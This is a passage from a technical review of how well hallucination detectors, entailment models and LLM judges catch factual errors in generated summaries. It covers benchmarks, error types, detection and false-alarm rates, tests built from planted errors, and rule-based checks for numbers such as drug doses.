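Training on medical text seems to make models more accurate and somewhat more robust. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that general-purpose models did worse than biomedical ones on the original test texts and were less robust when the texts changed. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), whose tasks included MedNLI, ClinicalBERT handled synonyms better than the other systems.

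RABBITS reports less favourable results. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 60% to 53% when brand names replaced generic ones. Two versions with additional medical training fell from 80% to 66% and from 85% to 70%. They still scored well above the original model after the swap, but lost about twice as much accuracy. Part of their gain evidently depended on the wording of the questions, and Gallifant and colleagues suggest that these versions may have been overfitted to the benchmarks.

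The SemEval results also suggest that knowing medical vocabulary isn't enough. BioLinkBERT and SciFive were both trained on biomedical literature, yet they missed more false statements than the general-purpose DeBERTa systems. The models differ in size and design, so this doesn't show that biomedical training hurts. Systems that used extra training data scored about 0.13 higher than the others on faithfulness and about 0.06 higher on consistency. However, several teams had generated altered statements much like those in the test, and Jullien and colleagues doubt that the gains would carry over to unfamiliar alterations.

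MedNLI, which seems a natural source of training data, has shortcuts of its own. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that its contradictory hypotheses often negate the premise or state that the patient is healthy, so a model gets little practice telling similar diagnoses apart. The neutral hypotheses are more useful because they often mention a different condition that occurs together with the one in the premise. Entailed hypotheses tend to use a broader term than the premise, and a model could learn from this to accept any related term, such as "metoprolol" when the source mentions only a beta blocker.

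Training directly on synonyms works better, at least for handling synonyms. After Araujo and colleagues added synonyms to the training data, one model's score for finding renamed diseases recovered from 0.35 to 0.81, and its score on the original texts fell by only about 0.02. But in the sentence-similarity task, the same kind of training reduced that model's correlation on the original pairs from 0.83 to 0.72. After similar training, Moradi and Samwald's models recovered an average of 11.3 points on altered text and gained 2.4 points on unaltered text.

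The available evidence suggests that medical training reduces errors with technical terms but doesn't eliminate them. It may also turn some false alarms into missed errors, because a model trained to accept many different names may become more willing to accept the wrong ones. None of the studies measured this effect. Training examples that pair both Lopressor and metoprolol succinate with the same sentence about metoprolol tartrate would discourage both false alarms and missed errors.

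None of these experiments tests a hallucination detector trained on MedNLI. All of them use biomedical text, so any conclusion about law or finance is by analogy. Legal terms raise an additional problem, because two terms can be equivalent in one document but not in another. An appellant is the original plaintiff in some cases and the original defendant in others, so even with correct definitions of all three words, a model has to determine from the source who lost in the lower court.

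## What annotated errors from real generators show

Planted errors can show whether a detector notices a wrong dose or a missing "not", but not how often language models make such errors. To measure that, people have to check generated text against its source and mark the errors. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) did this for news summaries and then tested whether entailment models could pick out the correct ones.

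Online workers checked 100 summaries from each of three systems. The system that reworded least made errors in 8% of its summaries, while the two that reworded more freely made errors in about 25%. Common mistakes were wrong subjects or objects, confused numbers, quotes attributed to the wrong person, and possibilities reported as facts. For example, one article said police cadets could be taking new courses "if" a judge approved the training materials, but the summary said the materials "are approved". The system made this error on its own, and it is the kind of dropped condition that fooled BERT in HANS.

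For the ranking test, Falke and colleagues collected five alternative summaries for each of 200 articles. They used the 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect summaries to test whether five entailment models ranked a correct one first. A second test used 373 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect sentence that the models compared with the same source sentence.

| Ranking by | Training data | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred |
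|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Summariser's own order | – | 42.1% | – |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

BERT removed a third of the summariser's errors, while the four older models made little difference or made the results worse. In a final test on 100 other articles, ranking with ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. Laban and colleagues later cited this increase, but it is weak evidence because ESIM improved 11 summaries and worsened 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers who ran the test did not have their BERT model ready for it.

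Laban and colleagues attributed such results to giving the models too much text at once. That explanation fits classifiers that receive whole documents, but not the study by Falke and colleagues, which had already scored texts sentence by sentence with the same formula as SummaC-ZS. SummaC's better results are therefore probably due in good part to stronger entailment models and training data.

The sentence test involved no aggregation, yet BERT scored the incorrect sentence above the correct one more than a third of the time. Even when BERT ranks the two correctly, their scores can be too close to be useful to a detector. One article described a house built for a former Australian prime minister that opened for inspection a day after his death. BERT gave 99% to the claim that the house was built for him and 96% to the claim that it "was built for inspection", so both would pass any ordinary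 threshold.

### How often generators make these errors

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives the most detailed count of error types. Three workers labelled each sentence in 2,250 news summaries, choosing from seven kinds of error. They found at least one error in 43% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and in 92% of those from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that follow the article's wording much less closely. The most frequent errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were wrong entities and unclear or wrong references, such as a pronoun pointing to the wrong person. In XSum, they were information absent from the article and wrong entities.

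These categories don't separate errors in numbers, negations and technical terms from other errors. The paper illustrates them with a text about the first Ebola vaccine, which US regulators approved in 2019 after an outbreak in 2014. Saying they "rejected" the vaccine is a relation error, as is using any other wrong verb. Saying they approved it in 2014 is a circumstance error, the same category as a wrong place. Entity errors include both swapped roles and all wrong names.

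In FRANK, summarisers built on pre-trained models such as BERT made fewer errors about who did what, when and where, and a larger share of their remaining errors concerned the links between sentences. Most wrong numbers and reversed statements would fall into the first group, so they may become rarer as generators improve. But all the summarisers in FRANK date from 2020 or earlier.

For *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) read 30 examples from each of two collections. In biographies written by GPT-3, 73% of the errors were invented facts, which included both fictitious awards and wrong dates. In answers written by ChatGPT, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences, such as attributing a claim to the wrong source or overgeneralising. Neither figure shows how often a number was wrong. The texts are also mostly news, encyclopedia entries and general questions. Discharge letters and annual reports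 contain far more figures and technical terms, so rates from news summaries would probably be too low for them.

### Detector scores on real errors

Pagnoni and colleagues compared automatic scores with their annotations. A metric can appear accurate simply because it gives higher scores to better summarisers, so they used correlations that control for the summariser and the dataset. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the correlation with human judgement was 0.36 for FactCC and 0.25 for DAE, which tests entailment for individual grammatical relations. On XSum, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.04. The drop looks less severe in rank correlations, which consider only the order of the scores and were 0.25 and 0.28 on XSum.

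Both metrics also did better on errors from older summarisers than on those from pre-trained ones, at least for CNN and Daily Mail. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors in the metrics' training data resemble the mistakes of older systems. If so, an unchanged detector can become less accurate as newer summarisers replace older ones.

Later benchmarks use text from newer generators. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *FaithBench* that popular detectors stay below 80% accuracy on AggreFact, which combines earlier sets of annotated summaries, and on RAGTruth, which covers answers, summaries and descriptions of data written by several language models. To find harder cases for their own benchmark, they ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most. Human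 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled 660 summaries.

| Detector | Helped select the summaries | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True-NLI | Yes | 50.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 51.4% |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Yes | 56.3% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | No | 50.5% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | No | 55.0% |
| HHEM-2.1 | No | 55.7% |
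| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | No | 57.7% |

These scores are a poor guide to ordinary performance. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so choosing summaries that detectors disagreed on guaranteed poor results for those detectors. MiniCheck's result is more informative because it had no part in the selection and still did no better. The same summaries seem to be difficult for all of these detectors.

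The scoring also disadvantages strict entailment models. Annotators labeled content "benign" if it was absent from the source but true or reasonable, and the benchmark counts summaries with no worse fault as acceptable. A detector therefore loses points for flagging a correct fact that is missing from the source, even though a check against the source should flag it. Benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

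General language models have since done much better on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues report balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini with a prompting method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o had scored 56.3% with the earlier prompt, so the new prompt probably accounts for most of the gain. Trained checkers can also compete with general models, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B took first place on LLM-AggreFact. But its announcement compared it with models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't tell from that result how it compares with the judges available in 2026.

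### A guaranteed detection rate and its cost

Instead of reporting accuracy at a default threshold, Sinha chose thresholds that guarantee a detection rate and then measured the false alarms. The method, called conformal prediction, begins with a set of known hallucinations. The detector gives each one a score, with higher values meaning less support, and the scores are sorted as $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of hallucinations, the threshold is

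$$\hat\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k\approx\alpha(n+1).$$

With 600 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 30th-lowest score. A new hallucination of the same general kind should score below it about 5% of the time. The guarantee covers missed errors, not false alarms.

The score in the main experiment was the average of three parts, two of which measured similarity between embeddings. The third used a BART language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI to find the answer sentence with the least support in the retrieved documents.

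| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Output of six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Sinha concludes that detectors can look excellent on synthetic errors and fail on real ones. But the synthetic errors in that comparison were answers to entirely different questions, which are much easier to spot than a changed digit. The result is a good reason to distrust crude tests, but it has little bearing on the planted errors in the experiments on numbers and negation. HaluEval's errors also seem to be only partly real, since ChatGPT apparently wrote them on request. The false-alarm rate on RAGTruth, which is closer to normal use, comes from only 65 correct answers,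 but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 77%.

On HaluEval, the BART entailment score on its own caught 94% of the errors but also flagged every correct answer. A combination of BART and DeBERTa caught 93% of the errors and flagged 57% of the correct answers, so the choice of entailment model makes a large difference. GPT-4o-mini, when asked whether each answer was faithful, flagged 7% of the correct answers.

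Sinha treats the last result as proof that reasoning succeeds where similarity fails. GPT-4o-mini did have higher overall accuracy, 80% compared with 67% for the two entailment models together, but it caught only 67% of the errors, and a hospital could not accept a checker that misses a third of them. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag 78% of correct answers if their detection rate were lowered to match GPT-4o-mini's. Without the same estimate for the entailment models, it is unclear how large the gap between them and GPT-4o-mini really is.

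### A better result for entailment

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, reached almost the opposite conclusion after comparing six ways of detecting hallucinations in answers from four open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Entailment came first with an average AUROC of 0.88, ahead of entailment with evidence from searches (0.66) and a Llama 3.3 70B judge (0.55). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Entailment also did best in every subject. Its lowest average was 0.80, on school science questions, and it separated correct and incorrect answers perfectly on questions about common misconceptions.

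The study used only 24 questions, eight for each subject. Eight answers from one model give at most $4\times4=16$ pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer. A perfect score on so few pairs is not very surprising, and Cherif urges caution about the exact values. Two of the question sets test general knowledge, which is a different task from comparing a summary with a document.

It is also unclear how much a classic entailment classifier contributed to this result. Cherif names DeBERTa-v3-large as the entailment model, with a language model splitting each answer into claims. But the paper also describes the entailment method as calling an online service and taking 18.5 seconds per question, and it states that all experiments ran through that service. The result is encouraging for the general approach of checking small claims against evidence, but it can't outweigh RAGTruth's larger sample.

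### What reviewers found behind MiniCheck's flags

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tests whether applicants' names affect how language models summarise their résumés. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each beginning with three sentences that had to contain only facts from the résumé. The researchers scored these sentences with MiniCheck, then examined 50 low-scoring examples of the third sentence.

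One of the researchers judged 40 of the 50 flagged sentences to be paraphrases that the résumé supported. Seven added a favourable gloss without inventing facts, and three contained real hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled the same sentences and found four hallucinations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found one. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the number of flags is an upper limit on unsupported content rather than an estimate of it.

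The audit used a cutoff of 0.6 instead of MiniCheck's usual 0.5, so some of these sentences would normally have passed. Three of the 50 sentences were hallucinations, so the true share among such sentences could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. Nobody examined the high-scoring sentences, so the audit can't show how many errors MiniCheck missed. It does suggest that MiniCheck handles rewording less reliably than its stable scores in the tests by Mujahid and colleagues implied, at least when a sentence condenses several job duties into a few words.

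### Whether the human labels are reliable

All of these scores depend on the human labels being correct. In FRANK, workers agreed with the majority verdict on whether a sentence was factual 91% of the time, but much of that agreement is expected because most sentences were clearly fine. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 for the kind of error. Agreement among FaithBench's specialists was sometimes no better than chance before they discussed their answers. Afterwards, it reached 0.75 on a similar scale for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong. Bao and colleagues note that even professionals can miss hallucinations.

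The rule for labelling whole summaries also matters. *TRUE* (2022), which converts several datasets to a common format, counts a FRANK summary as consistent only if a majority of annotators accepted each sentence. Many other datasets have a single human label for the whole summary. One wrong sentence should make that label "inconsistent", but a tired annotator may accept a summary that is mostly right.

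Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on four sets of summaries. They had five open language models judge every sentence and compared the human verdict with the minimum and the mean of each model's judgements. Human verdicts followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models on HaluEval and on the part of AggreFact that excludes CNN and Daily Mail. Results were mixed on the other two sets.

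One mistaken judgement can easily spoil a minimum, and this could produce the same pattern without any human error, so Zhang and colleagues had an annotator check 492 sentences. The models disagreed with the annotator on 10–29% of them, which was within the limits the researchers had derived for a valid comparison.

Their manual review is more direct evidence. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the "faithful" summaries in the non-CNN part of AggreFact, but only 2% in the CNN part. The annotator confirmed errors in 22 of 28 rejected sentences from the non-CNN part and 10 of 13 from the CNN part. If those rates held throughout, around three in ten "faithful" summaries in the non-CNN part would contain an error. On HaluEval, 24 of 27 rejected sentences were wrong, though many of the errors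 were scraps of website text in the original news summaries.

Labelling sentence by sentence does not fully solve the problem, because on two further datasets human verdicts on single sentences also followed the average of the smaller claims inside them. A sentence with four correct details and one wrong number may therefore be labelled "faithful", and a detector that catches the wrong number will be marked as raising a false alarm.

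Lenient labels also raise the scores of lenient detectors. Laban and colleagues found that averaging claim scores beat taking the minimum by about three points. If the benchmark included verdicts on whole summaries, some of that lead could reflect annotators who also averaged across claims. Agreement with such labels is the wrong goal for a user who cannot tolerate a single wrong dose.

### How a high average hides a blind spot

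Even with perfect labels, an overall score says little about a rare kind of error. If errors of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all errors and the detector catches a share $D_k$ of them, its overall detection rate is

$$D=\sum_k w_kD_k.$$

Suppose a test set contains 800 correct claims and 200 wrong ones, 10 of which have a wrong number. A detector misses all 10 wrong numbers, catches 90% of the other errors, and falsely flags 10% of the correct claims. It finds 171 of the 200 errors, so its detection rate is 85.5% and its balanced accuracy is 87.75%. A second detector that also caught 90% of the wrong numbers would have a balanced accuracy of 90%. A gap of about two points between detectors is common and would hardly attract attention, but the first detector would be useless for checking doses.

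AUROC behaves the same way, because it is also a weighted average over the types of error. If a detector scores 0.95 on most errors but only 0.5, no better than guessing, on the 5% that involve numbers, its AUROC is still 0.93. Sinha's guarantee of catching 95% of all hallucinations has the same weakness, because a detector can meet it while missing every wrong number, as long as wrong numbers make up no more than 5% of hallucinations.

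Reporting each error type separately helps only if the test set has enough examples of each. If a detector catches nine of the ten wrong numbers in a test set, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Estimating a rate of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 examples. Finding that many wrong doses could mean reading thousands of real summaries, and the annotators would have to notice every wrong dose.

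## Building adversarial tests and training on planted errors

Finding 140 wrong doses in real summaries is slow, but a tester can plant that many in correct claims within a day or two. Planted errors also have a known type and size, so the tester can score wrong numbers separately from other errors. The method works only if the edited claims are really false and the test also includes correct claims whose wording has changed about as much.

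### Building a test from correct claims

The tester starts with a claim that a person has checked against its source. Even summaries written by journalists need this check, because some contain errors. The tester also shouldn't select only claims that the detector under test accepts, because this leaves out correct claims that the detector wrongly rejects.

The next step is to plant one error in each claim and record its type. If a claim contained both a wrong dose and a dropped "no", a low score would not show which error the detector had caught. The origin of the wrong value also matters. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of factuality metrics, took wrong names both from the same article and from other articles. A detector can reject a name from another article simply because it does not appear in the source, but rejecting one from the same article requires matching people to what they did.

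Someone then has to check the edited claim against the whole source to confirm that it is false. For example, the record lists 50 mg in March and 25 mg in June, so changing "25 mg" to "50 mg" in "The patient has taken 25 mg twice daily" produces another true sentence. If 10% of the planted errors in a test are still true statements, a perfect detector will seem to miss 10% of the errors.

Each planted error also needs a matching harmless edit, preferably in the same part of the sentence.

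| Type | Correct claim | Planted error | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, large change | 25 mg twice daily | 250 mg twice daily | 0.025 g twice daily |
| Number, small change | 25 mg twice daily | 30 mg twice daily | 50 mg a day in two equal doses |
| Negation | No history of hyperkalaemia | A history of hyperkalaemia | Has never had hyperkalaemia |
| Technical term | Metoprolol tartrate | Metoprolol succinate | Lopressor |

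A detector that flags everything catches every planted error in the third column, and so does one that flags any wording not found in the source. Both also flag every harmless edit in the fourth column, which shows that they can't tell errors from harmless edits. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the harmless edits is far more useful, but it would rank last of the three if the test contained only errors.

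In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested FEQA, a checker that generates questions from a summary and compares the summary's answers with the source's. On one-sentence news summaries, FEQA rejected 94% of claims in which a word had been replaced by its opposite, but it also rejected 96% of correct claims from which only a phrase or clause had been removed.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports that some metrics' scores change more after harmless edits than after real errors are corrected. Adding sentences with no content raised scores on most of the metrics, so a test should also add such sentences to both correct and false claims.

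Finally, the tester reports the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each type of error, and for numbers also by the size of the change. If $x$ is the correct value and $x'$ the wrong one, the relative change is

$$\frac{|x'-x|}{|x|},$$

which is 20% for 30 mg and 900% for 250 mg. A test with four size ranges for numbers, plus groups for negations, exchanged roles and technical terms, has seven groups. With 140 planted errors in each, it needs 980 errors and as many harmless edits.

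### FactCC's training data

The same kinds of edit can produce training data. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used them to build FactCC because no large set of labelled summaries existed. They took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and treated each as a correct claim about its article. They also translated sentences into another language and back to get more correct claims with slightly different wording.

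Simple rules then made false versions of these claims. One rule replaced a name with another name from the article, and another did the same with numbers and dates. Others swapped pronouns, or added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was". The researchers also duplicated or deleted random words in both correct and false claims, so that clumsy wording would not be a clue to which claims were false. They trained BERT on the resulting 1,003,355 examples, about half of them false, to classify each claim given the whole article.

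Training on these artificial errors helped FactCC detect real ones. On 503 sentences from ten summarisation systems, which the researchers labelled themselves, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, while BERT models trained on MultiNLI or on a fact-checking dataset each reached 52%. On the sentence pairs collected by Falke and colleagues, FactCC scored the incorrect sentence higher 30% of the time, compared with 36% for that group's BERT model.

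Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which Kryściński and colleagues found easy to spot but hard to express as rules. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* also calls the rules a bottleneck because they can't imitate every kind of error.

### Results by type of error

Chen and colleagues read 140 of FactCC's mistakes. In the largest group, 31%, FactCC had rejected correct claims because they left out a detail. In another 12%, the claim changed a verb, adjective or noun. For example, a court had halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, and FactCC accepted the claim that the court "orders to restart" them. FactCC's training rules covered neither omitted details nor changes to ordinary words. In about 10%, FactCC was right and the human label was wrong.

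Chen and colleagues then wrote rules for four kinds of edit and applied each kind to six collections of sentences, which gave 24 test sets. When they checked 50 examples of each kind by hand, more than 90% had the right label. The table shows accuracy on the sentences from FactCC's test set. The first three checkers are ordinary entailment classifiers trained on MultiNLI without its neutral pairs.

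| Checker | Unaltered | Opposite words (all false) | Edited numbers (mixed) | Replaced names (mixed) | Shortened (all correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80% | 34% | 23% | 36% | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 83% | 17% | 31% | 35% | 92% |
| ELECTRA | 69% | 46% | 39% | 42% | 69% |
| DAE | 72% | 24% | 35% | 35% | 69% |
| FEQA | 78% | 29% | 42% | 50% | 70% |
| FactCC | 86% | 13% | 55% | 87% | 75% |

Every claim with an opposite word is false, so that column gives detection rates. The shortened claims in the last column are correct, so subtracting those figures from 100% gives false-alarm rates. RoBERTa caught 17% of the opposite words and flagged 8% of the shortened claims, so it accepted most claims of both kinds. FactCC flagged 25% of the correct shortened claims but only 13% of the false claims with opposite words. Its 86% accuracy on the unaltered sentences, the highest of the six, does not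 reveal this problem.

FactCC had trained on both replaced names and swapped numbers. It did well on replaced names but reached only 55% on edited numbers. Many of the mistakes may come from unfamiliar edits in the new test, such as inserting "more than" or changing "in 2019" to "two years before 2021". Training on one way of changing a number evidently doesn't teach a model to handle all the others.

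### Errors written by a model or by people

In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a language model that writes plausible false summaries. They cut phrases out of real summary sentences and trained a T5 model to fill the gaps from a shuffled list of phrases. To generate false summaries, they removed the correct phrases from the list, so the model had to use something else from the article or invent a detail. The sentence "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

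The false summaries were meant to match the real ones in style, length and vocabulary, so that only the article could be used to tell them apart. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples to MultiNLI and trained RoBERTa on the combined data. They report better results on four benchmarks than with equally large additions from FactCC or other document-level datasets, and attribute most of the gain to the variety of the errors. They also cite earlier work to explain FactCC's weaknesses, crediting *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) with showing that FactCC's errors have little variety and differ from those in summaries that heavily reword their source.

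Giving the generator more freedom makes the labels less certain, because a model that fills gaps with plausible text may write something true. Withholding the correct phrases from the generator reduces this risk but can't rule it out. Falsesum also replaces whole phrases, so a detector trained on it may get few examples of a single changed digit or prefix.

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) instead asked online workers to plant the errors by making one small change to a news summary so that it no longer matched the article. Most workers had to introduce a particular type of error, such as a wrong verb, a wrong subject or object, or a wrong time or place. The researchers checked every edit and found that 16% were of a different type from the one requested. In one edit, the value of a drug shipment rose from $105 million to $250 million, apparently because the worker took the number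 from the 250 kilograms of cocaine mentioned elsewhere in the article. A detector that only checked whether "250" appeared in the source would miss this error.

The finished benchmark contains 889 pairs of summaries. The metrics tested had AUROCs between 50% and 70%, compared with 70–84% on earlier benchmarks. All of them had trouble with errors built from information in the article, like the $250 million. The metrics that most often gave the false summary in a pair the lower score, such as BARTScore, tended to be poor at separating true from false summaries overall. A metric can rank every pair correctly and still classify summaries poorly with a fixed threshold if its scores vary more between articles than between the two summaries in a pair.

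BUMP's low AUROC values may understate how well the metrics recognise a wrong sentence. Each edited summary has several sentences and only one planted error, so the error barely changes the score of a metric that averages over sentences. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the original summaries may already contain errors. Comparisons within a pair are still fair, because the edited version has one more error than the original, but giving a faulty original a low score lowers a metric's AUROC.

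### Evaluation-as-Search

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, planted errors to test a language-model judge instead of an entailment classifier. They had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each of 239 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about meeting transcripts. GPT-5.2 also had to quote a transcript passage that contradicted the error. A program confirmed that each passage appeared in the transcript, but it couldn't check whether the passage contradicted the altered answer.

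The judge, which also ran on GPT-5.2, rated the altered answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness. A rating of 3 or lower on either scale counted as a detection.

| Planted error | Number | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or time | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 98% |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 55 | 95% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 | 79% |

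These counts imply 12 missed number changes, but according to the paper's text, 14 of the 20 missed errors were number changes and only one was a reversed claim. The detection rate for numbers would then be 75%. On either count, numbers were the judge's weakest category. Khairy and colleagues suggest that one altered digit barely disturbs an otherwise correct answer. The perfect result for times and order rests on only 12 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

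The experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate, because the researchers used only answers that the judge had rated 4 or 5 and made no harmless edits. All 20 missed errors received a 4. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the judge detected some loss of quality, but an answer rated 4 before the edit may not have dropped at all. Flagging every answer rated 4 would catch all 20 errors, but it would also flag every correct answer with that rating.

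The judge was built for a larger experiment, an adaptive search for questions that the assistants answer badly. A planning model reviews the earlier ratings and decides which kinds of question to try next, such as who made a proposal or which event came first. Another model writes the questions, the assistant answers them, and the judge rates the answers. The cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds of ten questions each.

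The planner also sees a score for each kind of question $d$,

$$\hat\mu_d+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}},$$

where $\hat\mu_d$ is the rate of failures found so far (near misses count half), $k_d$ is the number of questions of that kind, and $N$ is the total number of questions. The second term favours kinds that the search has rarely tried. After 100 questions, a kind tried three times without a failure scores 1.24, while one with five failures in 25 attempts scores 0.63.

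On five transcripts, 7.1% of the adaptive questions revealed a failure, compared with 4.5% of questions written all at once and 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random. The planner accounted for most of the improvement. Without the scores, 6.2% of the search's questions still revealed a failure, and the drop from 7.1% could be due to chance.

This search finds weaknesses in the assistant, not in the judge, and it can find only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge gives a 4 to an answer with a wrong number, the search records no failure and may move away from questions about quantities. Even so, invented quantities and false claims of completeness together made up 17% of the failures the search found.

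A tester could adapt the method to detectors by searching over kinds of edit and counting a success each time the detector accepts a planted error. Checking the labels would then matter even more, because a detector is right to accept an edit that leaves the claim true. If such edits were counted as successes, the search would produce more of them. The success rate would also overstate how often the detector fails in ordinary use, because the search concentrates on its weaknesses. A fixed set of edits is still better for estimating failure rates and comparing detectors.

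### Learning the habits of the error generator

Any method of planting errors leaves patterns, and a detector trained on its output can learn those patterns instead of checking the source. One of FactCC's published training examples replaces the name of a football coach, producing "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A model can reject that sentence without the article, because Bordeaux is not a plausible name for a coach. Real summarisers are more likely to replace one person's name with another's.

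Chen and colleagues found some evidence that the gains from such training can be narrow. They trained one version of FactCC on half of its original data, and another on the same half plus 34,912 examples made with their own four kinds of edit. On edited sentences from FactCC's test set, the added examples raised detection of opposite words from 9% to 80% and accuracy on edited numbers from 52% to 87%. False alarms on shortened claims fell from 14% to 3%.

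The gains on unaltered summaries were much smaller. Accuracy stayed at 88% on FactCC's test set and rose by one to four points on three others. On the heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, the second version still flagged 54% of the correct shortened claims, slightly more than the first. The large gains came from tests that used the same rules as the training data, so they can't show how well the model would handle errors from another generator. The small gains elsewhere don't prove that the model learned only the editing rules, because opposite words may be rare among real errors, in which case even a large improvement on them would barely affect overall accuracy.

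In Aarnes and Setty's experiment, training Qwen3-8B on altered numbers made it worse at judging real edits to numbers in Wikipedia. A checker for operator manuals also missed kinds of number changes that were absent from its training data.

The simplest precaution is to use different generators for training and testing. A detector trained on errors made by rules can be tested on errors written by people, as in BUMP, or by an unrelated language model. GPT-5.2 both planted and judged the errors in the meeting experiment, so the detection rates might differ with another model's errors. Khairy and colleagues did use Claude Sonnet 4 to set the expected ratings for a separate validation set of 90 answers, and the judge found 81% of the failures in that set.

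Using a different generator for the test errors is not enough if it produces the same types of error as the training generator. A tester can also leave one type out of the training data, for example by training on numbers and negations and testing on technical terms. FactCC was in effect tested this way when it scored 13% on opposite words, because its training rules included "not" but no opposite words. A good score on a type of error the detector has never trained on is better evidence that it compares the claim with the source.

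The tester can look for telltale patterns by training a simple classifier on the claims without their sources, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI. If the classifier can tell planted errors from harmless edits, the detector may be able to do the same without using the source.

People should check a sample of both kinds of edit, but quick checks by untrained workers are unreliable. When Kryściński and colleagues had online workers judge claims against whole articles, agreement between the workers was low (a kappa of 0.16). Highlighting the passages that FactCC considered relevant raised it to 0.25 and made the work 21% faster, though a model's highlights can steer people towards its mistakes. A tester who planted the error already knows the relevant source passage and can show it to the checker.

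Human-written errors have patterns too. When BUMP's workers could plant any error, 123 of their 196 edits introduced a wrong action, name or circumstance that wasn't in the article. The metrics had more trouble with errors built from the article's own content. Only one edit made a pronoun or other reference point to the wrong thing, although this was one of the most common errors that Pagnoni and colleagues found in real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Testers who have people write errors therefore have to assign the types, and real errors are the best guide to which types to include.

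## Rule-based checks for numbers, negations and terms

A rule-based check extracts particular items from a claim, such as numbers, negations or drug names, and compares them with the source in fixed steps, so it doesn't need training examples to tell 25 from 250. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, such rules beat a GPT classifier on altered numbers but did worse on the full set of news pairs.

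### Comparing numbers

A full number check has four steps:

1. Extract each quantity from the claim and the source, with its unit and what it measures. "Metoprolol tartrate 25 mg twice daily" gives the value 25, the unit mg, and a single dose of metoprolol tartrate as the thing measured.
2. Normalise the quantities, so that "twenty-five" becomes 25, 0.025 g becomes 25 mg, and two weeks becomes 14 days.
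3. Align each quantity in the claim with the source quantity that measures the same thing.
4. Compare the two values. If $v_c$ is the value in the claim and $v_s$ the value in the source, the claim passes when

$$|v_c-v_s|\le t,$$

where $t$ is the tolerance.

With a tolerance of zero, this check rejects 250 mg and accepts 0.025 g. Rounded figures need some tolerance, and a sensible choice is half a unit in the last digit of the claimed figure. Suppose a company's revenue was $1,284 million. A claim of "$1.3 billion" is off by $0.016 billion, within the permitted $0.05 billion, so it passes. A claim of "$1.2 billion" is off by $0.084 billion and fails. A fixed percentage is simpler but riskier, since a tolerance of 5% would accept 26 mg in place of 25 mg.

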